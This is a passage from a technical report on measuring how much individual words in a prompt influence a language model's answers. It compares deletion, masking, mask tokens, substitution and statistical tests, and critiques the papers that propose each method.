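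Scoring only the disputed tokens works better than scoring the whole sentence. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The researchers replaced a fact throughout the documents with a false one and asked again. A model that still gave the original fact had relied on its memory. They then compared ten methods for detecting such cases without asking again, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the documents scored 0.79 on average at the disputed token, but only 0.67 over the whole sentence. Removing one document at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Abbas and colleagues conclude that even the best signal measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

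A fall in log-probability also doesn't show what the model would have written instead. Removing "French" may lead to an answer about Cheddar, while removing another word may lead to the same answer in a different order, yet the log-probability can fall by the same amount in both cases. It can even fall when the generated text stays the same. If a token's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the software still picks it at temperature 0.

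The score also depends on which answer the model happened to give. One solution is to average over many answers $R$ sampled from the full prompt at temperature 1:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim p(\cdot\mid P)}\left[\log\frac{p(R\mid P)}{p(R\mid P_{\setminus k})}\right].$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) explains that averaging over sampled texts gives an estimate that is correct in expectation but can be negative, even though the true value cannot. The total fall for a single sampled answer is such an estimate, so a negative score means only that this particular answer became more likely.

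*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) uses the divergence to measure the importance of each token in prompts found by automatic search. The top token in each prompt had an outsized effect, while lower-ranked tokens had little. Prompts in ordinary language showed a similar pattern.

### Generating again

Scoring regenerated text requires only the model's written answers. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for any function that turns an answer into a number. A scalarizer can score each answer alone, as Hackmann and colleagues do with word count, or measure how similar the new answer is to the original. BERTScore, for example, measures similarity by using a small language model to match the words of two texts by meaning.

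A text score can show how the answers changed, for instance that they became longer, which a fall in log-probability can't. But it doesn't measure anything else about them. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) proves that sorting texts into groups and comparing how often each group occurs can't give a larger Kullback–Leibler divergence than comparing the texts themselves. Counting words sorts texts into groups, so it can hide a change in the model's answers, but any difference it shows beyond sampling error is real.

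Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the two approaches on summaries and question answering. The ranking from log-probabilities clearly differed from those based on text alone. It also performed best when they removed the top-ranked parts of the input and measured the damage in several ways, so they recommend log-probabilities where available. BERTScore came closest among the text-only measures. But in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people thought BERTScore explained the summaries better. The survey measured how convincing the explanations looked, so it is weak evidence about which approach is more accurate.

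### The noise floor of an absolute difference

The importance score of Hackmann and colleagues averages the absolute differences between paired answers. Suppose masking a word has no effect, and the model writes answers of 120, 200 and 160 words before masking and 200, 160 and 120 words after. The lengths are the same in a different order, but the differences are 80, 40 and 40, so the word gets an importance of about 53.

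The following calculation of how large this problem is on average is this report's own. Let the length of an answer vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the word have no effect. Two independent answers $X$ and $Y$ then have the same mean, so $X-Y$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $2\sigma^2$. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Setting $s=\sigma\sqrt2$ gives

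$$\mathbb{E}\,|X-Y|=\sigma\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

With a standard deviation of 40 words, a word that has no effect still scores about 45 on average, which is the noise floor. More runs bring the score closer to 45 but don't lower the floor, because each new pair adds another absolute difference with the same average. Hackmann and colleagues suggest five runs instead of three for more reliable scores, which reduces the scatter but not the floor. Averaging over more questions doesn't lower it either.

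Averaging the answers on each side before subtracting does help. The mean of $N$ answers has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$, so the floor becomes $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi N}$, or about 26 words for three runs. The same assumptions give the expected scores of words that do have an effect:

| True change in length | Single runs paired | 3 runs averaged first | 20 runs averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|
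| 0 words | 45 | 26 | 10 |
| 40 words | 56 | 43 | 40 |
| 90 words | 93 | 90 | 90 |

Large effects are visible in every column. But with single runs paired, a word that changes the output's length by 40 words scores only 11 points more than a word with no effect. With three pairs, the score of a word with no effect has a standard deviation of about 20, so the two words are practically impossible to tell apart.

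The floor also rises with $\sigma$, which differs between questions, so noise could explain part of the positive correlation in the suffix experiment.

### Separating an effect from noise

The simplest remedy is to keep the sign of each difference. For a word with no effect, positive and negative differences cancel, so the average tends to zero as the number of runs grows. With a standard deviation of 40 words, the signed average has a standard error of 33 words for three runs and 8 for fifty. The signed average also shows the direction of the change. But real effects can cancel too, if a word lengthens the answers to some questions and shortens the answers to others. Taking absolute values only after averaging the runs for each question avoids this, but a smaller noise floor remains.

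Another remedy is to measure the noise directly by running the unchanged prompt many more times, treating half of the answers as if they came from an altered prompt, and computing the usual score. Repeating this gives a null distribution, the range of scores to expect from a word with no effect. A word counts as important only if its score is higher than nearly all the scores in that distribution.

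*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) uses a related control. It inserts an irrelevant sentence into a prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves in a request for a sorting function, and checks that the sentence scores close to zero. But a sentence that strange might change the answer, so repeated runs of the unchanged prompt are a cleaner baseline.

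A permutation test gets a null distribution without further model runs. It pools the answers to both prompts, shuffles which answer belongs to which prompt, and recomputes the score. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real grouping. Unlike Breiman's shuffle, which is used to compute an importance score, this one is used to judge a score already computed. Three answers per prompt are too few, because the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1. There are only 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, and swapping the groups leaves an absolute difference unchanged.

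*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) develops a test of this kind for any change to a prompt. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The test measures how far apart two sets of similarities are: those among answers to the original prompt, and those between these answers and answers to the changed prompt. One has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because two similarities that involve the same answer aren't independent.

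One experiment added "Act as a doctor" or another role to the start of a medical question. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4's answers, but their effect sizes were between 0.20 and 0.25. "Act as a comedian" did have a significant effect, with an effect size of 0.32. Since noise produces an effect size of roughly 0.2 here, 0.32 is less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero.

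### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, apply the same idea to each word of a prompt. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, has these steps:

1. For each word, find several neighbours, meaning words with a similar meaning. In the experiments GPT-4 supplied synonyms.
2. Swap the word for one neighbour and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
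3. Sample many answers to the original prompt and to the altered one. The published code draws 40 of each by default, and the experiments used a temperature of 1.
4. Convert every answer into an embedding.
5. Compute the energy distance between the two sets of embeddings, and a p-value from 500 shuffles.
6. Average the distances and the p-values over all neighbours, and over all places where the word occurs.

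The energy distance compares the gaps between the two sets with the gaps inside each set. If $d$ is a distance, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are answers to the original prompt, and $Y_1'$ and $Y_2'$ are answers to the altered one, it is

$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\,d(Y_1,Y_1')-\mathbb{E}\,d(Y_1,Y_2)-\mathbb{E}\,d(Y_1',Y_2').$$

If the swap changes nothing, all three averages are equal and $E$ is zero. The formula printed in the paper is the same except that it uses a similarity instead of a distance, which reverses the sign. Suppose answers to the same prompt have an average similarity of 0.9, and answers to different prompts 0.6. The printed formula gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.6. With distance defined as one minus similarity, the result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. Using the printed formula would rank the words in reverse order and give p-values near 1 for the most important ones. The code in the appendix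 uses cosine distance and is correct.

The code has a small noise floor because its averages within each set include the zero distance from each answer to itself, which makes them slightly too low. For a word with no effect and $n$ answers per prompt, the expected score is $2\bar d/n$, where $\bar d$ is the typical distance between two answers. With 40 answers and a typical distance of 0.1, that is 0.005. This floor shrinks as the number of answers grows, unlike the floor of a mean absolute difference. The p-values remain valid because the shuffled scores include it too.

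The main illustration is a pair of requests for legal advice. In one, the alleged crime had the most influence on the answers, as it should. In the other, the answers were sensitive to the person's name, which Rauba and colleagues present as a reason for further investigation. That is the best use of the method, because the name was irrelevant to the case and any clear effect is suspicious.

Another example, a software contract, is harder to interpret. The words "agreement", "California" and "AI software" had a large effect, while "product" and "governed" had little, and the paper takes this to confirm that the model attends to the right terms. But the shading is relative to the other words in the prompt, so some word will be darkest even if all the differences are noise. Replacing a word with a synonym also doesn't test the effect of removing it. If "briefly" replaces "concisely", the answers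 will probably stay short and "concisely" will score near zero, although deleting it might add 90 words to each answer.

Averaging the p-values is a further weakness. One neighbour with a p-value of 0.001 and another with 0.9 average to 0.45, which hides a strong effect. If there is no effect to find in either of two independent tests, their average p-value falls below 0.05 only 0.5% of the time, so the procedure is much stricter than it appears. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words was significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model is stable, but the result could also mean that the test was too weak.

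They also ranked the words of the clinical prompt for seven models and found little agreement. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The models may rely on different words, or the rankings may be mostly noise. Repeating the analysis on the same model would show which explanation is right.

### Testing many words at once

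A prompt of 20 words requires 20 tests. If none of the words has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The tests usually share one set of answers to the original prompt, so false positives can occur together. If those answers happen to be unusually short, every altered prompt will seem to produce longer answers.

Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 words, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. A lower threshold requires more shuffles. A common safeguard counts the real grouping as one of the shuffles, so with 500 shuffles the p-value can't be lower than 1/501. That is low enough for at most 25 words, while 100 words need at least 1,999 shuffles. Extra shuffles take little compute because they reuse the same answers. Gohari Sadr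 and colleagues also use a significance test for their replacement score.

Under Rauba and colleagues' approximation, testing 100 words takes about 2.4 times as many answers per prompt as testing one, if the chance of detecting a given effect is to stay at 80%. Long prompts also seem to weaken the effect of each part. When Rauba and colleagues lengthened the medical prompt to 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect.

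### Replacing the runs with a trained surrogate

Replacing each of a prompt's 100 words with three synonyms, one at a time, and sampling 40 answers per replacement takes 12,000 answers, plus 40 for the original prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this sampling by training a separate model on prompts and answers collected in advance. That model scores whole sentences, so it can't measure the importance of a single word.

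The surrogate assigns a number, called an energy, to any combination of prompt and answer sentences. (The name has nothing to do with energy distance.) Training lowers the energy of real pairs and raises that of false ones, such as part of a prompt combined with part of the answer to another prompt. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the answer, $y_T$. It gives each prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1. If $\tilde x$ is the prompt with these weights $\hat m$ applied, and $x-\tilde x$ is the remainder, training minimises

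$$\mathcal{E}(\tilde x,y_T)-\mathcal{E}(x-\tilde x,y_T)+\lambda\lVert\hat m\rVert_1.$$

The selected sentences should fit the answer and the rest should not. The last term penalises selecting too many sentences. Once trained, the interpreter needs no further calls to the language model.

This saves money but weakens the evidence. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, since it learns which sentences tend to go together, whereas deleting a sentence and running the model again tests what the sentence does. The surrogate would probably also work poorly on a system prompt that never changes, because a sentence that is in every training prompt can't help to tell real pairs from false ones. A constant column gets no permutation importance for the same reason.

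### How the text score decides which words matter

Scores for length and for topic naturally pick out different words. Measures meant to capture the meaning of an answer can also disagree with each other. Rauba and colleagues repeated their role experiment with several of these measures. They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers to a medical question unchanged, and the other four (comedian, robot from the future, conference reviewer and child) to alter them. The table gives the number of roles with a significant effect at the 5% level. BLEU and ROUGE-L are older scores based on the words that two texts share.

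| How answers were compared | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, Ada embeddings | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, Jasper embeddings | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Energy distance with cosine | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| BLEU | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The paper's results don't support its description of the decisions about significance as consistent across distance measures. The order of the roles is more stable, with the child and the comedian at or near the top under most measures. Every role had a significant effect under the energy distance, which Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis uses. This may be correct, since "Act as a nurse" may well change the wording of an answer slightly. With enough answers and a sensitive measure, almost any word will have a significant effect, so the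 size of the effect matters more than the p-value.

The embedding model needs checking as well. Hackmann and colleagues tested three models on paragraphs about five topics, including sports, music and phishing. A small English model separated the right topic from the others best, while a multilingual model did not separate them clearly. A topic score built on the multilingual model could give "Python" a low importance even if deleting the word removed all programming content from the answers.

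## Deleting or masking a word

There are several ways to write a prompt without one of its words, and they don't all mean the same thing.

A shop's chatbot might have a system prompt containing the sentence "Do not mention prices unless asked". The table shows the result of deleting each word in turn and closing the gap, and of masking it with an underscore instead. On its most natural reading, each result is the same request, a different but fluent request, or a broken sentence.

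| Word | After deletion | Result | After masking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do | Not mention prices unless asked | Same request, clumsily worded | _ not mention prices unless asked | Same request |
| not | Do mention prices unless asked | Different request | Do _ mention prices unless asked | Same request, if "not" fills the gap |
| mention | Do not prices unless asked | Broken | Do not _ prices unless asked | Roughly the same ("discuss", "quote") |
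| prices | Do not mention unless asked | Broken | Do not mention _ unless asked | Broken |
| unless | Do not mention prices asked | Different request | Do not mention prices _ asked | Broken ("unless" and "if" both fit) |
| asked | Do not mention prices unless | Broken | Do not mention prices unless _ | Broken |

Deleting "not" from "Do not mention prices unless asked" reverses the instruction. Suppose the text score is the number of prices in an answer, and customers ask about opening hours and delivery. The chatbot mentions no prices with the full sentence, an average of one per answer without the sentence, and four with "Do mention prices unless asked". The word "not" therefore has an importance of 4, while the whole sentence has an importance of 1. The word scores higher because deleting it replaces the instruction with its opposite instead of removing the instruction.

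Masking "not" may have almost no effect, because "not" is the most natural word for the gap and the model may answer as if it were still there. The word could therefore rank first of the six words under deletion and near the bottom under masking, even if both measurements are correct.

Deleting "unless" also changes the meaning, but less visibly. "Prices asked" are the prices a seller asks for, so the sentence becomes a ban with no exception. Customers who ask for a price would no longer get one. But if none of the test questions is about prices, the chatbot mentions no prices with or without the word, and "unless" scores zero.

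The broken sentences are out-of-distribution inputs, like the five-room flat of 30 square metres, though probably less extreme, because ordinary web text contains plenty of dropped words and unfinished sentences. But their meaning is still unclear. "Do not mention unless asked" might stop the chatbot from volunteering discounts or delivery times, and the score for "prices" would then include the effects of this wider ban.

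### Moving the rest of the prompt

Deletion also changes the position of every later token. Deleting "not" moves "asked" from sixth word to fifth, and everything after it, including the customer's question, moves up too. Language models use position to keep track of word order, so the output could change slightly even if the deleted word had no influence. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, note that masking is also sensitive to position, because how a model represents a token often depends on the token's position.

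The shift is probably a minor problem when only one word is deleted. Many current models use the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. Deleting "not" leaves the distance between "prices" and "asked" unchanged, and moves "Do" and anything before it only one place closer to the words after "not". Deleting a section of 300 tokens brings the text before it 300 places closer to the text after it.

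An underscore keeps the later tokens in place only if it takes up as many tokens as the word it replaces. A word such as "step-by-step" is usually several tokens, so a single underscore would still shift the tokens after it. Using one placeholder per token would prevent the shift but reveal the missing word's length in tokens.

Some systems can't close the gap left by a deleted word. Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, built a model that judges the sentiment of video clips from words, sound and picture. It keeps every position and fills gaps with a learned "missing" token, so that the three streams stay aligned. In their main tests they masked words only after another language model had converted the text into vectors, so the vectors of neighbouring words could carry information about the masked ones. When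 they deleted the characters before this conversion, the model's macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight) fell from 0.639 to 0.607. Replacing a word in a prompt with an underscore avoids this leak, because the model never receives the word.

### The placeholder as part of the prompt

An underscore can mark a blank in a form or school exercise, join words in computer code, or mark italics in some text formats. "Do not mention _ unless asked" looks like an unfilled template, and the model might ask what belongs in the blank. The measured importance of "prices" would then include the effect of the underscore.

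*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a visible marker can change a model's output. It gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its parts left out, and asked them to list what was missing. The 4,302 pairs consisted of poems with missing lines, sequences with missing numbers, and proposed software changes with missing lines of code. The original and the copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is short for these models.

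Fu and colleagues scored the lists with F1, which is 100 for a perfect list and falls for missing or wrong items, so a model couldn't do well by copying out the whole document. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average of 71.2. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3, and Mixtral did worst, with 14.7. The best score for software changes was only 40.0.

The models found added text much more easily than removed text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on software changes. The researchers suspect the difference comes from the models' attention, which can pick out a token that is present, while a deletion leaves no token to pick out.

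They tested this by marking each gap with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or ten underscores. The table shows the average F1 over the three kinds of document.

| Model | Silent gap | "Missing line" | Ten underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

Both markers helped all three models, and the words usually helped more than the underscores. This is consistent with the explanation from attention but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where each gap is. The model then only has to look up the line that stood there, which would make the task easier for any reader. The models date from early 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the size of the benefit may be different now.

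Silent deletion has an advantage here for importance scores, which depend on how the model would respond if the word had never been there. A model that doesn't notice the gap gives that response, but a run of underscores adds the information that something is missing. This effect may be weaker in a system prompt than in *AbsenceBench*, where the models were instructed to look for omissions.

A simple control is to add an underscore to the prompt without removing any words, as in "Do not mention _ prices unless asked". If this changes the answers about as much as replacing a word with an underscore does, the score for that word may reflect little more than the placeholder. The control is imperfect because the added underscore suggests that a word is missing when none is.

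### The dispute over mask tokens

Researchers who can run a model themselves can also replace a word with a special token from the model's vocabulary, such as the mask token in BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT's developers replaced random words with this token during training and had the model predict the original words from the surrounding text.

For models of this kind, there are good reasons to prefer the mask token to other placeholders. One alternative is to set the numbers that represent the word to zero. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) points out that this assumes zeros carry no information, and learns a neutral set of numbers from data instead. Another is the padding token, which software adds to short texts to make them the same length as longer ones. According to *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023), the padding token is untrained, so its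 representation may be close to some words and far from others. The mask token has replaced many different words in training, and its representation should ideally be equally close to each.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares a model's outputs for texts made entirely of mask tokens and texts made entirely of padding tokens. A neutral input should give an output near zero. For texts of 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 with masks and 0.80 with padding. For a single token, the two outputs were about equally far from zero, at 1.36 and 1.40. The test is also weak evidence about a mask in the middle of a sentence, where the neighbouring words affect how the model processes it.

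Models that write text by predicting the next token usually have no mask token. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless apply masking to 50 such models. They study how small layout changes, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", alter the effects of words and word combinations in a multiple-choice question, and they compute these effects by masking words in every combination. In their view, a mask token cancels a word's meaning without creating an out-of-distribution input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim in the same words.

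The tokens that Qin and colleagues actually used make this hard to accept. They took whatever each vocabulary offered:

- For Llama 2 and Mistral, they used the token for unknown words.
- For the first OLMo models, they used the padding token.
- For Llama 3, they used a reserved token, which probably never occurred in the training text.
- For most of the Qwen models, they used the end-of-text token.

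The end-of-text token normally separates unrelated documents in training data. Replacing "prices" with it suggests that one document ends after "Do not mention" and another begins with "unless asked". The replacement is therefore not neutral, and the resulting input is unfamiliar to the model.

The choice of mask token could affect their results. They found that 60–80% of the notable effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half when the layout changed, even when the model's answer stayed the same. These effects all come from the model's output on masked questions. If that output is partly arbitrary, some of the instability may come from the masks instead of from how the model handles the intact question. Repeating the analysis with a different mask token would help separate these two causes.

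Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that models trained only to predict the next token have no usable baseline for a missing word, because a removal is valid only if training included the kind of input it creates. Next-token training normally uses complete text, so the model never learns what an empty position means. When zeros or padding tokens replace a word, the model has to extrapolate, which is the same problem that shuffling causes in tabular data.

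They favour diffusion language models, which learn to restore text with missing tokens. In each training step, the software picks a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_t$ is the text with those positions masked, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}-\log p(x^i\mid x_t)\right],$$

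the average surprise at the correct hidden tokens. Since the rate varies from nearly 0 to nearly 1, text with a single masked word is an ordinary input for such a model. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that built a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters called Steerling-8B, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The basic argument still seems right, because a model can't learn the meaning of a token that its training never used.

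But masking a word isn't the same as removing it, because a diffusion model is trained to infer hidden words from their context. In "Do _ mention prices unless asked", the best guess is "not". Masking then resembles conditional permutation, so a predictable word can score low even if the model relies on it heavily.

Steerling-8B's own importance scores also depart from the argument. They come from integrated gradients, which moves from the mask's representation to the word's in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds at each step. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a path through states from the model's training, but only the two ends of the path represent actual tokens, and the points in between are mixtures that no training text contains.

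For next-token models, a typed underscore is probably a better placeholder than a reserved token, because web text contains many fill-in-the-blank exercises. Deleting the word is even better when the remaining sentence is fluent and isn't a different request.

### Training on incomplete text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied the problem of unfamiliar inputs in text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Earlier researchers had objected that, when a model does worse on masked text, nobody can tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing for a single trained model, because replacing the word is clearly what changed the prediction.

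Their own objection is that the score depends on accidents of training. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in the sentiment data. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 95% chance of being positive and gives the lone mask 50%. The importance of "superb" is then 45 points. A second model, trained on the same data from different random starting values, might also give "superb" 95% but give the mask 80%, which lowers the importance to 15 points. People don't expect an importance score to depend on random starting values.

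Hase and colleagues then compared five removal methods on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. One task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and the other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained ten copies of each model per task, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured the loss of accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy had to come from the method:

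- The mask token and the attention mask, a setting that makes the model ignore a token while keeping its position, did best.
- Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on film reviews.
- Replacing the token's representation with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on the same task.
- Averaging the predictions over likely substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

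They treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text is to the model. This is reasonable but not exact, because a mask also shows where words are missing and how many, which might help the model. The good result for the mask token also comes from models whose original training included it, so it offers little support for using masks in next-token models.

Their remedy, counterfactual training, gets the model used to incomplete text by adding a copy of every training example with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This improved accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods they retested, including deletion. It lowered accuracy on complete text by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Most of the gap between deletion and masking therefore seems to come from the text a model was trained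 on rather than from the methods themselves.

Retraining is of little use for explaining an existing chatbot because it produces a different model, whose importance scores may not hold for the original. Vendors of closed models also rarely allow this kind of retraining. It may also be unclear what the model should learn from a prompt with missing words. A film review keeps its label when some words are missing, but "Do not mention prices unless asked" has no obviously correct response once "not" is removed.

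### Missingness bias

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the act of removing parts of the input. Sridhar and colleagues illustrate it with a model that classifies brain scans. The model correctly detected a tumour in a complete scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. An importance score would wrongly credit those areas for the diagnosis.

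To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class before and after removal. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the complete inputs and $\mathcal{D}'$ the same kind of inputs with each part removed at random with some fixed probability. If $\mathrm{Class}(f(x))$ is a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class, then

$$\mathrm{MissingnessBias}(f)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}'}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\Big).$$

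The averages are the shares of inputs in each class, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. For example, suppose a model sorts customers' messages into complaints and questions. It labels 50% of the complete messages as complaints but 80% of the masked ones. The bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats.

A bias of zero doesn't guarantee reliable scores, because the shares stay the same if as many messages switch in one direction as in the other. A positive bias isn't always a fault either. If angry words make a message a complaint, masking them should reduce the share of complaints, but the measure counts this real loss of information as bias.

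Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without changing the model. Their method, MCal, takes the scores $z$ that the model gives to the classes and applies

$$R(z)=Wz+b,$$

where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. If masks always add 2 to the score for "complaint", subtracting 2 solves the problem. They fit $W$ and $b$ on pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the masked input matches the original prediction for the complete one. With $m$ classes there are only $m^2+m$ numbers to fit, or 20 for a question with four possible answers. The fitting problem is convex, which means that standard methods will find the best solution. The bias varies with the share of words removed, so they fit a separate correction for each level of masking.

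For language, they tested Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, replacing between 0% and 90% of the words with the made-up string "UNKWORDS". MCal reduced the bias, and on MedQA it also improved accuracy on masked questions. Training the model further on masked questions worked less well than the results for tables would suggest, leaving a bias of 0.170 on MedQA and 0.152 on MedMCQA, compared with less than 0.007 on each of three medical tables. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, since a simple adjustment of the output can remove much of it.

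That conclusion needs care, because the correction is fitted to give the same answer with and without the missing words. If a masked word was the reason for the answer, the answer should change, but the fitting procedure counts that change as an error. MCal adjusts only the class scores, so it can't restore the missing word, but it can make the overall shares of the answers look right even when the model has lost the evidence it needs.

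The correction changes which words appear important. In one example, GPT-4o mini had to choose between four drugs. After calibration, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine, a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs) gained importance, while the anatomical term "suprapubic" lost some. This ranking makes more medical sense, but Sridhar and colleagues say it needs expert review and further tests of faithfulness.

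MCal also requires a short, fixed list of possible answers and access to the model's scores for them. For a model that writes freely, the classes would be all the tokens in its vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, $W$ alone would have 10 billion entries, more than the 8 billion parameters of the Llama model in the experiment. A simpler $W$ with one weight per token would need far fewer entries, but it would correct only the choice of the next token, not the content of a whole answer.

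## Replacing a word with another word

Replacing a word with another real word can keep the sentence fluent. The method closest to conditional permutation draws substitutes from the words that fit the context and averages the change in the output. In "Do not mention prices unless asked", the substitutes for "prices" might include "names", "politics" and, often, "prices" itself.

This requires a probability for every candidate word. BERT is a convenient source, because it learned by guessing hidden words.

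### Averaging over the words that fit

Two groups published this method in 2020. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, score word $i$ of a text $x$ as

$$r(x_i)=f(x)-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{\setminus i})\,f(x_{\setminus i},v).$$

Here $f$ is a classifier's probability for the class of interest, $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ hidden, and $p(v\mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability that a language model gives to word $v$ in the gap.

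One argument against deletion uses an imaginary sentiment classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative. Deleting a word from "It's a masterpiece" usually makes the sentence ungrammatical and flips the label, so even "a" looks important. Deleting a word from a negative review leaves the label negative, so no word looks important. Both results reflect how the classifier handles grammar, not sentiment. Replacing "masterpiece" with a word that fits, such as "classic" or "failure", avoids the problem because the sentence stays grammatical.

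*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) gives the example of a film review, "good film, but very glum", which a classifier labels positive with 98% probability. Harbecke sampled 100 substitutes for each word from BERT. The table shows some of these substitutes, with the probability of a positive label after each replacement.

| Hidden word | Substitute | Times drawn | Probability of positive |
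|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 34 | 0.98 |
| good | nice | 10 | 0.46 |
| film | looking | 11 | 0.96 |
| film | news | 5 | 0.02 |
| glum | bad | 26 | 0.003 |
| glum | short | 11 | 1.00 |

Substitution compares a word with its likely alternatives, not with its absence as deletion does. The word "glum" gets a positive score, as if it made the review more favourable, because its most common substitute was "bad". Deletion gives almost all the credit to "good". The substitution score for "good" is lower, partly because a third of the draws put "good" back.

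Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation of the output over the substitutes, which measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position, regardless of which word is there. In the score for a single table row, the variance term is this standard deviation squared, and the other term is $r(x_i)$ squared.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use the same average but compare log-odds instead of probabilities. If $\bar f$ is the average output over the substitutes, their score is

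$$\log_2\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}-\log_2\frac{\bar f}{1-\bar f}.$$

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so a full average takes that many runs of the classifier for each word. Kim and colleagues skipped every token with a probability below 0.00001. This left 791 candidates on average, and the scores still correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full average.

On film reviews, words that people had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average when a model proposed the substitutes, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. The lower score is an improvement, since neutral words should matter little to a sentiment classifier. But the scores also depend on the model that proposes the substitutes. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, without changing the classifier, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.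 The extra training probably made both words easier to guess, which lowers a word's score no matter how the classifier uses it.
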